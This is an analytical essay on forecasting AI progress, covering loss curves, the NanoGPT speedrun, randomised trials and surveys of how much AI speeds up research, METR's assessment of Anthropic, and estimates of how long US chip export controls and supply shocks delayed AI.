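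Anthropic's loss curve, which its chief science officer published on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), provides a comparison. According to METR, as reported by Techkoll, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly, partly because it had kept falling earlier while OpenAI's was nearly flat. This fits gw's explanation of the difference, since a company that never stalled has less catching up to do. But catching up at OpenAI doesn't explain why Anthropic sped up at all. A cause common to both companies, such as help from AI or larger data centres, may account for part of the change. The companies measured their losses on different text, so subtracting one curve from the other wouldn't show how much.

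METR was also puzzled that the ECI and its own capability index show no break in early 2026. In a research note of 5 December, three of its researchers suggested that models differ both in how well they predict text and in how well they use a long answer. Improvements in using long answers could raise benchmark scores while the loss barely changes, and the balance between the two abilities has varied among OpenAI's models. This would explain why scores rose in 2024 without better pretraining. For 2026, it would mean that progress in using long answers slowed while pretraining improved, much as expected from the argument about reinforcement learning. The researchers offer this only as a possible explanation, and nine months is a short time to detect a break in a noisy index.

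The published losses don't show whether the speed-up came from a backlog of human research, AI-assisted research, or larger training runs. Pachocki wrote that an avalanche of pretraining advances, like the recent one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027, but the fall in loss began in February 2026. Figures for the computation used to train each model would show how much of the fall came from larger runs. The other two causes will become easier to tell apart over time, because a backlog runs out. The loss would take under five months to fall from 0.76 to 0.70 at the new pace, compared with almost three years at the old one.

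### A contest with a complete log

Outsiders can check causes much more directly in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants must reach a fixed loss on a fixed body of text using eight H100 chips. Every record comes with its code, so anyone can see what changed. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 people set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

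In April 2026, METR (2026) classified all 77 records by how original the idea was and where it came from. "Shallow" records came from steps such as upgrading a software library, and "moderate" ones took some expertise. Together they gave a speedup of about 21 times. Because speedups multiply, deeper ideas account for the remaining factor of about 1.5. Techniques imported unchanged from papers or libraries gave a factor of 6.7, adapted techniques gave 3.0, and ideas invented in the contest gave 1.6. On a logarithmic scale, techniques imported unchanged contributed more than half of the progress and inventions about a seventh.

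The contest also shows how a break in a trend can mislead. Record 12 adopted FlexAttention, a newly released software library, and ran 30% faster. One statistical test placed the main structural break in the series at that record, but progress per record was slower after it. METR's classification suggests that progress slowed because later records relied more on invention, not because FlexAttention harmed research, as someone with only the chart might conclude. The first 20 records mostly brought the contest up to date with published research, and only one came from an invention. About a third of the later records did, and inventing methods is slower work than importing them.

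METR warns that the log contains only ideas that worked. It can show that shallow changes produced most of the speedup, but not that shallow ideas are more likely to succeed than deep ones, because nobody recorded the failures. The missing failures also limit claims about AI agents as researchers. Four records are credited jointly to an AI agent and a person, and METR rated all four shallow to moderate, much like recent records by people alone. Nobody knows how many failed attempts the agents made or how much the people guided them. METR (2026) noted in July that reports of AI contributions to such problems are biased towards successes.

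One remedy is to examine whole series instead of individual successes. In August METR (2026) examined seven long-running optimization problems, including the speedrun, the chess program Stockfish and the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how quickly the work grows with the size of the matrices. None showed a clear change of slope. That changed for the exponent in November, when OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that it is exactly 9/4, as Andreas Maier reported that month. Decades of earlier work had lowered the best known upper bound only to about 2.37.

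### How soon someone else would have found it

Even when the cause of a gain is certain, the size of the gain overstates its effect on dates if someone else would soon have made the same gain. FlexAttention was public, and the speedrun had a new record about every nine days on average. If the contestant who adopted FlexAttention hadn't done so, someone else probably would have within weeks.

Suppose a discovery raises the pace of progress from $g$ to $g'$, and a rival would otherwise have made it after a time $R$. Without the first discoverer, progress would have continued at $g$ until $R$ and at $g'$ from then on. For any milestone that comes after $R$, the discoverer saves

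$$R\left(1 - \frac{g}{g'}\right)$$

The time saved doesn't depend on the distance to the milestone. If the discovery brings only a one-off gain, the rival's version closes the whole gap, and later milestones arrive on the same date as before. The time saved can be as long as $R$ if all later research has to wait for the discovery, but it can't be longer.

The table applies the formula to a discovery that shortens the doubling time from 7 months to 3.6 months, starting from 27 hours with a target of 2,000 hours.

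| Wait for the next discoverer | Months saved |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.5 |
| 4 months | 1.9 |
| 12 months | 5.8 |
| Nobody else finds it in time | 21 |

The expected wait for a discovery gets shorter as more laboratories compete to make it. If four laboratories work independently, each with a constant monthly chance of success and an average wait of two years, the expected wait for the first success is six months.

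The Chinese company DeepSeek released its open reasoning model R1 in January 2025, four months after OpenAI previewed o1. That gap probably understates $R$, because OpenAI had already shown that the approach worked. Anthropic's trend sped up a year or more after OpenAI's, but that delay may reflect how long the method took to scale up more than who could have discovered it. Assuming a wait of 4 to 15 months, OpenAI's lead brought the 2,000-hour target forward by about two to seven months, even if reinforcement learning caused the entire acceleration.

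Good evidence on simultaneous discovery in AI is scarce, and a selection effect distorts what there is. A team that comes second often drops the project or keeps quiet about it, so discoveries look more dependent on one laboratory than they were. The speedrun would allow a direct test. METR suggests starting AI agents from an earlier point in the contest and comparing their progress with what people achieved from there. The same set-up could measure how long agents take to rediscover the method behind a particular record, provided they had not learned it from their training data.

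How much a single discovery matters also depends on whether progress comes from many small improvements or a few large ones. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates, which suggest that algorithmic progress halves the computation needed for a given level of performance every six to eight months. Epoch AI points out that this "algorithmic progress" includes better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of public training methods and data from 2019 to 2025. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. Many people can collect and filter text, so if one group doesn't make a typical improvement in data, another may soon do so.

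Those experiments used at most $10^{19}$ FLOP, a tiny fraction of a leading training run, so they could miss the most important discoveries. Patel and Han suggest that better methods mattered mainly because they made much larger runs possible. A separate 2025 paper by Gundlach and colleagues, which METR cites, found that the largest efficiency gains came from innovations whose benefits grow with scale, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Delaying such a discovery by a year or two could have mattered a great deal, whereas someone else could have set most of the speedrun's 77 records a few weeks later.

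## Measure how much AI speeds up AI research

If AI speeds up AI research, every new model is an event that shortens the timeline, because it helps its developer build the next one sooner. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) describes a loop in which more capable AI does more research, and the added research effort produces more capable AI. Small gains from this loop would add up. At a steady 3.6 months per doubling, the time horizon would take 22 months to go from 27 hours to 2,000 hours. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, it would take about 17 months.

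Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research requires comparing how fast researchers work with AI to how fast they would have worked without it. This gets harder as AI improves, because fewer researchers will agree to work without it.

### The 2025 trial

METR ran a randomised trial between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers chose and described tasks from their own projects. METR then decided at random, for each task, whether the developer could use AI, and compared how long the two groups of tasks took.

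Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, but the developers believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster.

The slowdown result is out of date because it concerned the models of early 2025. The gap between measured and felt speed still matters, because much of the later evidence is people's own estimates of how much faster they work.

### The developers and tasks that went missing

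METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined. Together they submitted more than 800 tasks. METR published the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026).

| Group | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
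| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both later intervals are consistent with AI having no effect. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than these figures, because the people and tasks with the most to gain from AI had left the sample. More developers than before refused to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusals more common.

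Other problems arose after METR had assigned the tasks. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If developers abandoned the slowest of these tasks, the remaining ones would make working without AI look faster than it was. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also struggled to say how long each task had taken. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the method "now unreliable".

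Missing tasks can distort a trial even if everything else works perfectly. In an invented example, a developer has ten tasks, each of which would take her 10 hours by hand. She withholds from the trial any task that AI would finish in an hour, because she doesn't want to do it by hand.

| | Older model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Six tasks | 9 hours each | 9 hours each |
| Two tasks | 5 hours each | 1 hour each |
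| Two tasks | 1 hour each | 1 hour each |
| True saving over all ten | 34% | 42% |
| Tasks withheld | 2 | 4 |
| Saving the trial measures | 20% | 10% |

The better model saves her more time, but the measured saving halves. Someone who compared the two trials would conclude that AI had become less useful.

Developers' forecasts allow a partial check on this in the real data. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found a 12% speed-up on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% across the sample. This supports METR's view of the direction of the bias. It can't show how large the bias is, because these are only the tasks that developers were still willing to risk doing without AI.

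Time saved can also overstate the value of AI. Suppose one of the developer's withheld tasks would take her 10 hours without AI and 1 hour with it, but the result is worth only 3 hours of her time. She would never have done the task without AI, so using AI gains her the equivalent of 2 hours, not 9. A trial that included every withheld task would therefore measure speed better, but it could overstate the gain in useful work.

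### Surveys of people who use AI

METR (2026) tried to separate speed from value in a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI. The median answers to three questions about the value of their work were between 1.4 and 2 times.

Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part in the survey, though the rate was much higher among its staff and their contacts. People who get a lot out of AI may be more willing to answer questions about it. If so, surveys would tend to overstate AI's benefits, while trials would tend to understate them because enthusiastic developers stay out. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's staff gave lower answers than any other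 group, possibly because they remembered the 2025 trial.

Anthropic's surveys of its own staff have produced much higher figures. For Claude Opus 4.5, heavy users reported a median speed-up of 2 times and a mean above 3 in a survey with fewer than 20 respondents, according to a thread that wunan quoted on LessWrong. In March 2026, a Slack poll of 130 people gave a median of 4 times, which Anthropic published in the system card (technical documentation) for Claude Mythos Preview. By October, staff voting with emoji put their average speed-up at about 12 times. The sample and the method changed each time, so these figures do not establish a trend. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research asks what question produced the fourfold figure and how long people spent answering it.

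One could try to correct such figures using the 2025 trial. Developers in the trial thought tasks took about 0.8 times as long with AI, but the tasks took 1.19 times as long, so they overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing by that factor reduces a reported speedup of 2 times to 1.3 times, and one of 4 times to 2.7 times. But the factor comes from 16 people, some of whom were new to AI tools, and nobody has measured it since.

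### Counting code

Anthropic also reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors added eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), writing for METR, worked out what this implies for research. He used a Cobb–Douglas function, a standard economic formula for output that needs more than one input:

$$Y = C^{\beta} N^{1-\beta}$$

Here $Y$ is a researcher's output, $C$ is the amount of code, $N$ is the amount of everything else (thinking, planning experiments, writing), and $\beta$ is the share of time spent coding before AI. If code rises by a factor $M$ and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor $M^{\beta}$. If coding took half the time, eight times as much code would make a researcher $8^{0.5}$, or 2.8, times as productive. Productivity would rise by a factor of 1.9 if coding took 30% of the time and 4.3 if it took 70%.

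Kwa's estimate is less sensitive to how easily extra code can substitute for other work. In the extreme case, where every piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work, researchers who used to spend half their time coding could at most double their code output, even if coding became instantaneous. An eightfold rise in code output is therefore evidence against such a strict bottleneck.

That inference holds only if the new code is as useful as the old, which is doubtful. A count of code covers the part of research that AI speeds up most, and it goes up when code is merely longer. In the 2025 trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Dividing the eightfold rise by a middle value of 1.83 reduces it to 4.4, and with that adjustment Kwa's more detailed models estimate that researchers are about twice as productive. People also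 use AI to write things they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a tool at METR, one of Kwa's examples, that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks. Kwa's own central estimate is that researchers are about 2.5 times as productive, and he notes that some of his colleagues disagree.

### From faster researchers to faster research

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and an experiment that takes a week to run still takes a week if AI writes the code in a minute. Kwa uses a formula of Greenblatt's in which the speed of research is proportional to

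$$L^{0.55} K^{0.45}$$

where $L$ is the researchers' work and $K$ is computing power. With $K$ fixed, the gains shrink considerably:

| Speed-up of researchers' work | Speed-up of research |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 |
| 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 2.1 |
| 12 | 3.9 |

The system card that reported the fourfold survey result also said that AI was "well short of" doubling Anthropic's overall pace. A real fourfold gain would have more than doubled that pace under this formula, so either the staff overestimated their gains or computing power matters more than the formula assumes. For example, if the exponent on researchers' work were 0.4, a fourfold gain would speed up research only 1.7 times. Nobody has measured the exponents well enough to choose between these explanations.

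Judgement is another possible bottleneck. The same system card described the acceleration as concentrated in engineering rather than in deciding what to try. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now try far more ideas. But the experiments they used to skip were presumably the ones they thought least promising, so running twice as many experiments would produce less than twice as much progress.

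Faster research need not speed up AI progress by the same factor either, because some of the progress comes from larger training runs. If larger runs supply a third to a half of normal progress and keep growing at their old rate, research has to go 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. She gives researchers' work and computing power equal weight, so the work has to speed up by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Because good ideas also get harder to find as people use them up, she thinks the figure at Anthropic may now be about 10.

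Cotra notes that this fits the 12-fold average from the emoji poll. The agreement is weak support, because the poll is the kind of self-report that was inaccurate in 2025.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Cotra's calculation starts from METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that they dated models by when most employees could first use them, and included models that Anthropic never released. This avoids the errors of judging a company by its public releases. According to Mowshowitz, including the internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times to 1.9.

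The estimate of 1.9 comes from Anthropic's version of the ECI, and its interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic's pace before late 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later rise.

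METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thought other factors had played a large part in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But companies also use compute for experiments, and Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company whose researchers became more productive would have good reason to buy more of it. Counting growth in experiment compute separately, he puts AI's share below 50%.

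Greenblatt's formula shows why. If researchers' work and computing power for experiments both double, research goes twice as fast. Doubling the work alone would make it only 1.46 times as fast, which is 46% of the increase. Whether AI caused the rest depends on what would have happened without it. If Anthropic bought the extra computing power only because AI had made its researchers more productive, none of the increase would have happened without AI. If Anthropic would have bought the computing power anyway, much of the increase would have happened without AI.

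Davidson infers from METR's report that extra research work has already doubled the pace of progress without computing power becoming a bottleneck, which would rule out the strongest bottleneck views. That doesn't follow if computing power grew too. He still considers a later bottleneck plausible. METR saw no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

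Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes other limits on METR's independence. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

Small differences in the estimate matter because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace, if AI is plausibly the cause. In the public version of its August Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought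 those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Designs that would lose fewer people and tasks

A trial could assign whole developers, projects or teams to work with or without AI. Developers could then not withhold individual tasks, and the results would reflect changes in what people choose to work on. But METR expects even more developers to refuse if they might have to give up AI completely. Such a trial would also yield much less information. METR's second trial averaged 14 tasks per developer. If it had assigned whole developers, and the results of any two tasks by the same developer had a correlation of 0.3, its 800 tasks would have given only as much information as about 160 independent ones, and the confidence interval would have been about 2.2 times as wide. Assigning teams would widen it further, and a leading laboratory is unlikely to take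 AI away from several of its teams for months.

Paying people to submit the tasks they would rather withhold keeps the original design but can be expensive. A task that takes 20 hours by hand costs $3,000 at $150 an hour. The median respondent to METR's survey said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI for that month, so an offer of about that size might persuade only half of them. The half who refused would be those who valued AI most, so the original problem would remain. A cheaper variation would give each unpopular task only a 10% chance of being assigned to the group without AI. The analyst could then count each unpopular task in that group ten times to make up for those assigned elsewhere. More developers might accept those odds, but a few long tasks could dominate the result.

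METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a design in which no one has to work without AI. METR gave all participants eight hours of active working time to speed up the same program, which fine-tunes an AI model, and randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus group's eight-hour results after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This comparison is useful for estimating how much a new model shortens the timeline, because the realistic alternative to a new model is the previous one. However, a single well-defined task shows little about deciding what to research, and the study didn't measure how much faster either group was than people without AI.

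The cheapest remedy is to work out how much the missing tasks could matter. If they make up a share $w$ of the hours that all the work would take by hand, and AI saves a fraction $s$ on the submitted tasks and $x$ on the missing ones, the total saving is

$$(1-w)\,s + w\,x$$

AI saved the new developers in METR's trial 4% of their time. If they withheld a fifth of their work from the trial, and AI would have saved between 4% and 90% of the time on that work, the total saving is between 4% and 21%. If they withheld two-fifths, it could be as high as 38%. This calculation requires developers to log the tasks they withhold and guess how long each would take by hand, and those guesses may be poor. The range is also wide. With a fifth of the work withheld, it runs from 6% more time to 30% less once the trial's sampling error is included.

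## Estimate how long a restriction or supply shock delayed AI

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China to slow Chinese AI. The delay is hard to estimate because nobody can see how Chinese AI would have developed without the restrictions. Measuring how much AI speeds up research is hard for the same reason. There is also only one China to study, so researchers can't run a randomised trial.

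### The rules and DeepSeek's success

US officials issued the first rules on 7 October 2022, covering AI chips and the equipment for making them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes how they closed loopholes in October 2023 and December 2024 and further limited the chipmaking tools that China could import. In January 2025 they added a broader framework that also covered, for the first time, the weights (trained parameters) of the most advanced closed models. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the next administration rescinded it in May, before its main obligations took effect. The framework could have delayed Chinese AI only if companies changed their plans in anticipation of it.

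DeepSeek released its model V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Epoch AI estimates that training V3 took $3.4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, about a sixth as much as GPT-4, yet a March 2025 version of V3 scored 11 points higher than GPT-4 on the ECI. R1 scored about the same as Grok 3, which the American company xAI trained with almost 90 times as much computation and released a month later.

Many people concluded that the controls had failed. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a Brookings article from that January arguing that the controls "may actually be accelerating" Chinese progress by forcing engineers to use limited computing power more efficiently. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) maintains that the controls have substantially slowed China, and that they affect the whole ecosystem more than any single training run. A company with enough chips to train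 one good model may still have too few to serve millions of users or try hundreds of other ideas.

Neither side could learn much from V3. DeepSeek reported training it on H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rules and which the United States restricted only in October 2023, so the model's success did not test the later rules. Its low cost was also less surprising than it seemed. If algorithmic progress halves the computation needed for a given level of performance every six to eight months, matching GPT-4 should have required 6 to 11 times less computation after the 21 months between the two models. DeepSeek did somewhat better than that, since V3 surpassed GPT-4.

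The success was likely under both readings, so it didn't rule out either. If the controls delayed China by five months, Chinese companies would still release impressive models, only five months later. R1's release date is slightly more informative than its existence. R1 came out a little over four months after OpenAI previewed o1, so if DeepSeek needed that preview to know that the approach worked, the controls can't have delayed R1 by more than that.

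### How far behind Chinese models are

To measure the gap between US and Chinese models on a given day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model and finds how long ago the best US model last had the same ECI score, within one point. From 2023 to late 2025, the gap averaged 7 months and ranged from 4 to 14. The gap grows by a day every day until a Chinese company releases a better model, so it depends heavily on release dates. The 14-month peak came in May 2024, when a Chinese model surpassed GPT-4 for the first time.

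The choice of tests matters at least as much. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about 8 months behind the best US models, but the lag was about 2 months on the benchmarks DeepSeek reported. CAISI had committed to its tests before seeing the results, and some of the tests were private. V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78% on a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, but they scored 90% and 96% on public graduate-level science questions. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June, matched a US model from six months earlier overall and one from four months earlier in cybersecurity.

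A change of tests can also suddenly create a gap in scores between US and Chinese models. 祁 (2026) explains in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* that the testing company Artificial Analysis added harder and more private tests to its index in late October 2026. A Kimi model from the Chinese company Moonshot ranked fourth in the world under the old tests but much lower under the new ones. The best US model now scores 65 and the best Chinese model 47.

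Analysts disagree about whether the gap between Chinese and American AI models is widening or narrowing. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) said that it had closed almost completely, and The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) gave Stanford's figure as 2.7%. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* contrasted CAISI's widening gap with independent measurements that showed it roughly constant. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that open models, which anyone can download and which mostly come from China, trailed by four to seven months, down from six to ten in early 2025. In July 2026, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) cited analysts who thought the gap could narrow to weeks. By November,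 *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) was warning of a lag of up to nine months.

A gap measured in months can also shrink because the leader speeds up. The record ECI score rose by roughly 7 points a year before reasoning models and 14 points a year afterwards. A country that always stays 7 points behind is 12 months behind at the old pace and 6 months behind at the new one.

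### What a narrowing gap can hide

Difference-in-differences is the standard way to estimate the effect of a policy that applies to one group and not another. It compares the change in the affected group with the change in the other group over the same period:

$$\hat\delta = (Y_{\text{China, after}} - Y_{\text{China, before}}) - (Y_{\text{US, after}} - Y_{\text{US, before}})$$

Here $Y$ is capability and $\hat\delta$ is the estimated effect. Subtracting the US change removes anything that affected both countries equally, such as a new training method that everyone adopts. The estimate assumes parallel trends, meaning that both countries would have improved by the same amount without the rule.

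Suppose China is 12 months behind when a rule takes effect and 8 months behind three years later. Assuming parallel trends, the gap would have stayed at 12 months without the rule, so the estimate is that the rule sped China up by 4 months. But if China was already catching up, the gap would have narrowed anyway. If it would have reached 3 months without the rule, the rule delayed China by 5 months.

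The estimate depends on how the analyst extends the earlier trend. If the gap had shrunk from 15 months to 12 in the year before the rule, the analyst could assume that it would have kept shrinking by 3 months a year or by one-fifth a year.

| Without the rule, the gap would have | Gap after three years | Delay, given an actual gap of 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed the same | 12 months | −4 months |
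| Shrunk by a fifth each year | 6.1 months | 1.9 months |
| Shrunk by 3 months each year | 3 months | 5 months |

A longer record from before the rule could help choose between the last two rows. The ECI has no such record for the real controls, because Epoch AI's data begin in January 2023, three months after the first rules.

Nobody appears to have published a credible estimate of how many months the controls delayed Chinese AI. The closest study is *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026), which tracks how often programmers copied software projects on GitHub around the three main rules and an earlier US chip law. It compares projects related to language models with other projects, and infers users' regions from the time of day. Copying measures programmers' interest and is weak evidence of what Chinese models can do. Interest in language models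 would also have surged without the rules, because ChatGPT appeared less than eight weeks after the first rules and R1 seven weeks after those of December 2024.

Forecasts about the controls therefore assume an effect that nobody has measured. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, governments tighten the controls and stop Chinese companies from copying US models, and democracies have a commanding lead. In the other, governments don't do this, and China is close to the frontier.

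### Building a synthetic China

When no single country makes a good comparison, researchers can build one out of several. This method, synthetic control, gives each unaffected country $j$ a weight $w_j$ and uses the weighted average as the counterfactual:

$$\hat Y_{\text{China}}(t) = \sum_j w_j\, Y_j(t), \qquad w_j \ge 0, \quad \sum_j w_j = 1$$

The researchers choose weights that make the average follow China as closely as possible before the rule. Any gap that opens afterwards is the estimated effect. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) used synthetic control to include countries that did not qualify for its difference-in-differences analysis, because the method does not strictly require parallel trends.

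Researchers judge whether an effect could be chance by pretending that the policy hit each comparison unit in turn and checking whether the real case stands out. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) did this with 32 comparison sections of an online forum. The real case would stand out most among the 33 by chance with a probability of 1 in 33, or 3%. For a restriction on China, perhaps five other countries have developed a long enough series of notable language models to serve as comparisons. China would stand out most among the six by chance with a probability of 17%, so even an enormous effect could not pass the usual 5% test.

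Synthetic China would also consist mostly of the United States, because a weighted average can't exceed its highest member and every other country is well behind China. The method then has most of the same problems as comparing the two countries directly.

### Why the comparison misleads

Governments choose the targets of restrictions deliberately. The United States restricted China, the rival that seemed most likely to catch up and the country whose unrestricted progress would have been hardest to predict from that of other countries. If China would have improved faster than the comparison countries without the restrictions, any method that assumes it would have improved no faster will understate the delay.

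Stockpiling makes it harder to date the effect of a restriction. A company that expects a ban buys chips early, which raises its computing power before the ban and maintains it for a while afterwards. A study of the year after the ban may find no effect, even if the company falls behind later, when its rivals have newer chips.

Smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad weaken the restriction. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) says that smuggled chips fill many of China's AI data centres. An estimate would then apply only to the restriction as it was actually enforced, and stricter enforcement could have a much larger effect. If losing 40% of its computing power delayed a country by 2 months, losing 90% would delay it by about 9 months, assuming the delay is proportional to the number of doublings of computing power lost.

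Secrecy makes even computing power hard to measure. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found fewer new Chinese systems in 2021 and 2022 and more again in 2024, but its database covers only 10 to 20% of Chinese computing power. The drop is weak evidence of the controls' effect because it began before them, and because Chinese owners may have kept building systems without announcing them.

Copying can hide a delay completely. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) distinguishes the capabilities China develops itself from those it gets from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and other routes. Suppose Chinese companies could build models 20 months behind the frontier on their own but only 8 months behind by copying. If the controls increased the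 20 months to 26, the measured gap would stay at 8. The delay would appear only if American companies prevented copying or stopped producing better models to copy.

The restrictions also affect the comparison group, the United States. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent US developers build products on Chinese open models, so anything that slows China may slow them a little. But chips that Nvidia could not sell in China may have gone to American companies and sped them up. If the rules set China back 3 months and moved the United States forward by 2, the gap would widen by 5 months, which overstates the delay to China by 2 months.

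Some companies may have been limited more by money than by export controls. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes the shortage of computing power at Chinese laboratories to limited capital as well as export controls. Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Rules that let a company obtain 20,000 chips have no effect on its computing power if it can afford only 15,000, but reduce it by a third if it can afford 30,000.

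Even a proven delay to Chinese models might not delay AI. By Epoch AI's measure, American companies have developed every frontier model since 2023. Suppose an American company would reach a milestone in January 2030 and a Chinese company would reach it in June. Delaying the Chinese company until November would not change when the milestone is first reached. A forecaster has to say whether the timeline is for the first AI to reach the milestone or the first Chinese AI to do so.

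### Shortages of chips and memory

Supply shocks hit every country at once, so there is no unaffected group to compare. A rough alternative is to work forward from the lost computing power. If computing power doubles every $d$ months and a shock removes a fraction $c$ of it, the setback to computing power in months is

$$d \log_2 \frac{1}{1-c}$$

Second Thoughts gives a doubling time of 7 months for the world's installed AI computing power. AI progress also depends on better methods, so a delay in computing power delays AI by less. If larger training runs account for a third to a half of normal progress, and methods keep improving at their usual rate, the delays are as follows.

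| Computing power lost | Setback to computing power | Delay to AI |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.3 months | 0.8 to 1.1 months |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.3 to 3.5 months |
| 90% | 23 months | 8 to 12 months |

These delays are probably somewhat too short, because researchers also need computing power to find better methods.

The chip shortage of 2020 to 2022 is unlikely to have delayed AI by even the month in the first row. A lost chip delays AI only if somebody would have bought and used it. The worst shortages were of cheap, older chips, such as those that control displays. Advanced AI chips were also hard to buy, but most laboratories would have run out of money before they ran out of chips to buy.

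By that standard, computing power was scarcer in 2026. Rental prices for four-year-old H100 chips had been falling but then began to rise sharply, according to Second Thoughts, because demand was high enough to occupy every available chip, old or new. Memory was also scarce. One analyst expected AI to use most of the world's production of DRAM, the main kind of computer memory, in 2026 and 69% in 2027.

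AI companies caused this memory shortage themselves, so whether it delayed AI depends on the comparison. AI was less advanced than it would have been with unlimited memory, but more advanced than if companies had ordered fewer AI chips. Other buyers also absorbed much of the shortage. In forecasts that Android Authority reported in December 2026, the research firm IDC expected shipments of phones and PCs to fall by about 14% that year.

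However, AI can't keep taking memory from phones for long. Raising AI's share of memory production from 69% to 100% would allow only about half a doubling, or less than four months of growth at the current pace, if each unit of computing power still needs as much memory. After that, growth would depend on building new factories and using memory more efficiently. A shortage that lasted past that point could slow progress for years.

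Whether a delay lasts depends on how supply recovers. If computing power resumes its old growth rate from a lower level, every later milestone stays late. If manufacturers work through the backlog, computing power returns to its old path, and later milestones arrive close to their original dates because only the experiments that nobody ran in the meantime are lost. Investment in AI chips and demand for them after 2022 suggest that computing power returned to its old path after the pandemic shortage, so the shortage's effect on the date of a milestone in 2028 is probably close to zero.

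### A war over Taiwan

A war could stop production of new chips while leaving most existing ones in use. Taiwan has the vast majority of the world's advanced chip factories, and factories elsewhere rely on Taiwanese suppliers. Some semiconductor specialists think replacement factories would take at least three years to build, and that replacing the lost expertise could take a decade or more.

Let $s$ be the share of normal progress that comes from more computing power and $H$ the length of the halt. Progress then continues at $1-s$ of its normal pace. Once production resumes at its old growth rate, a milestone that still lies ahead is late by

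$$sH$$

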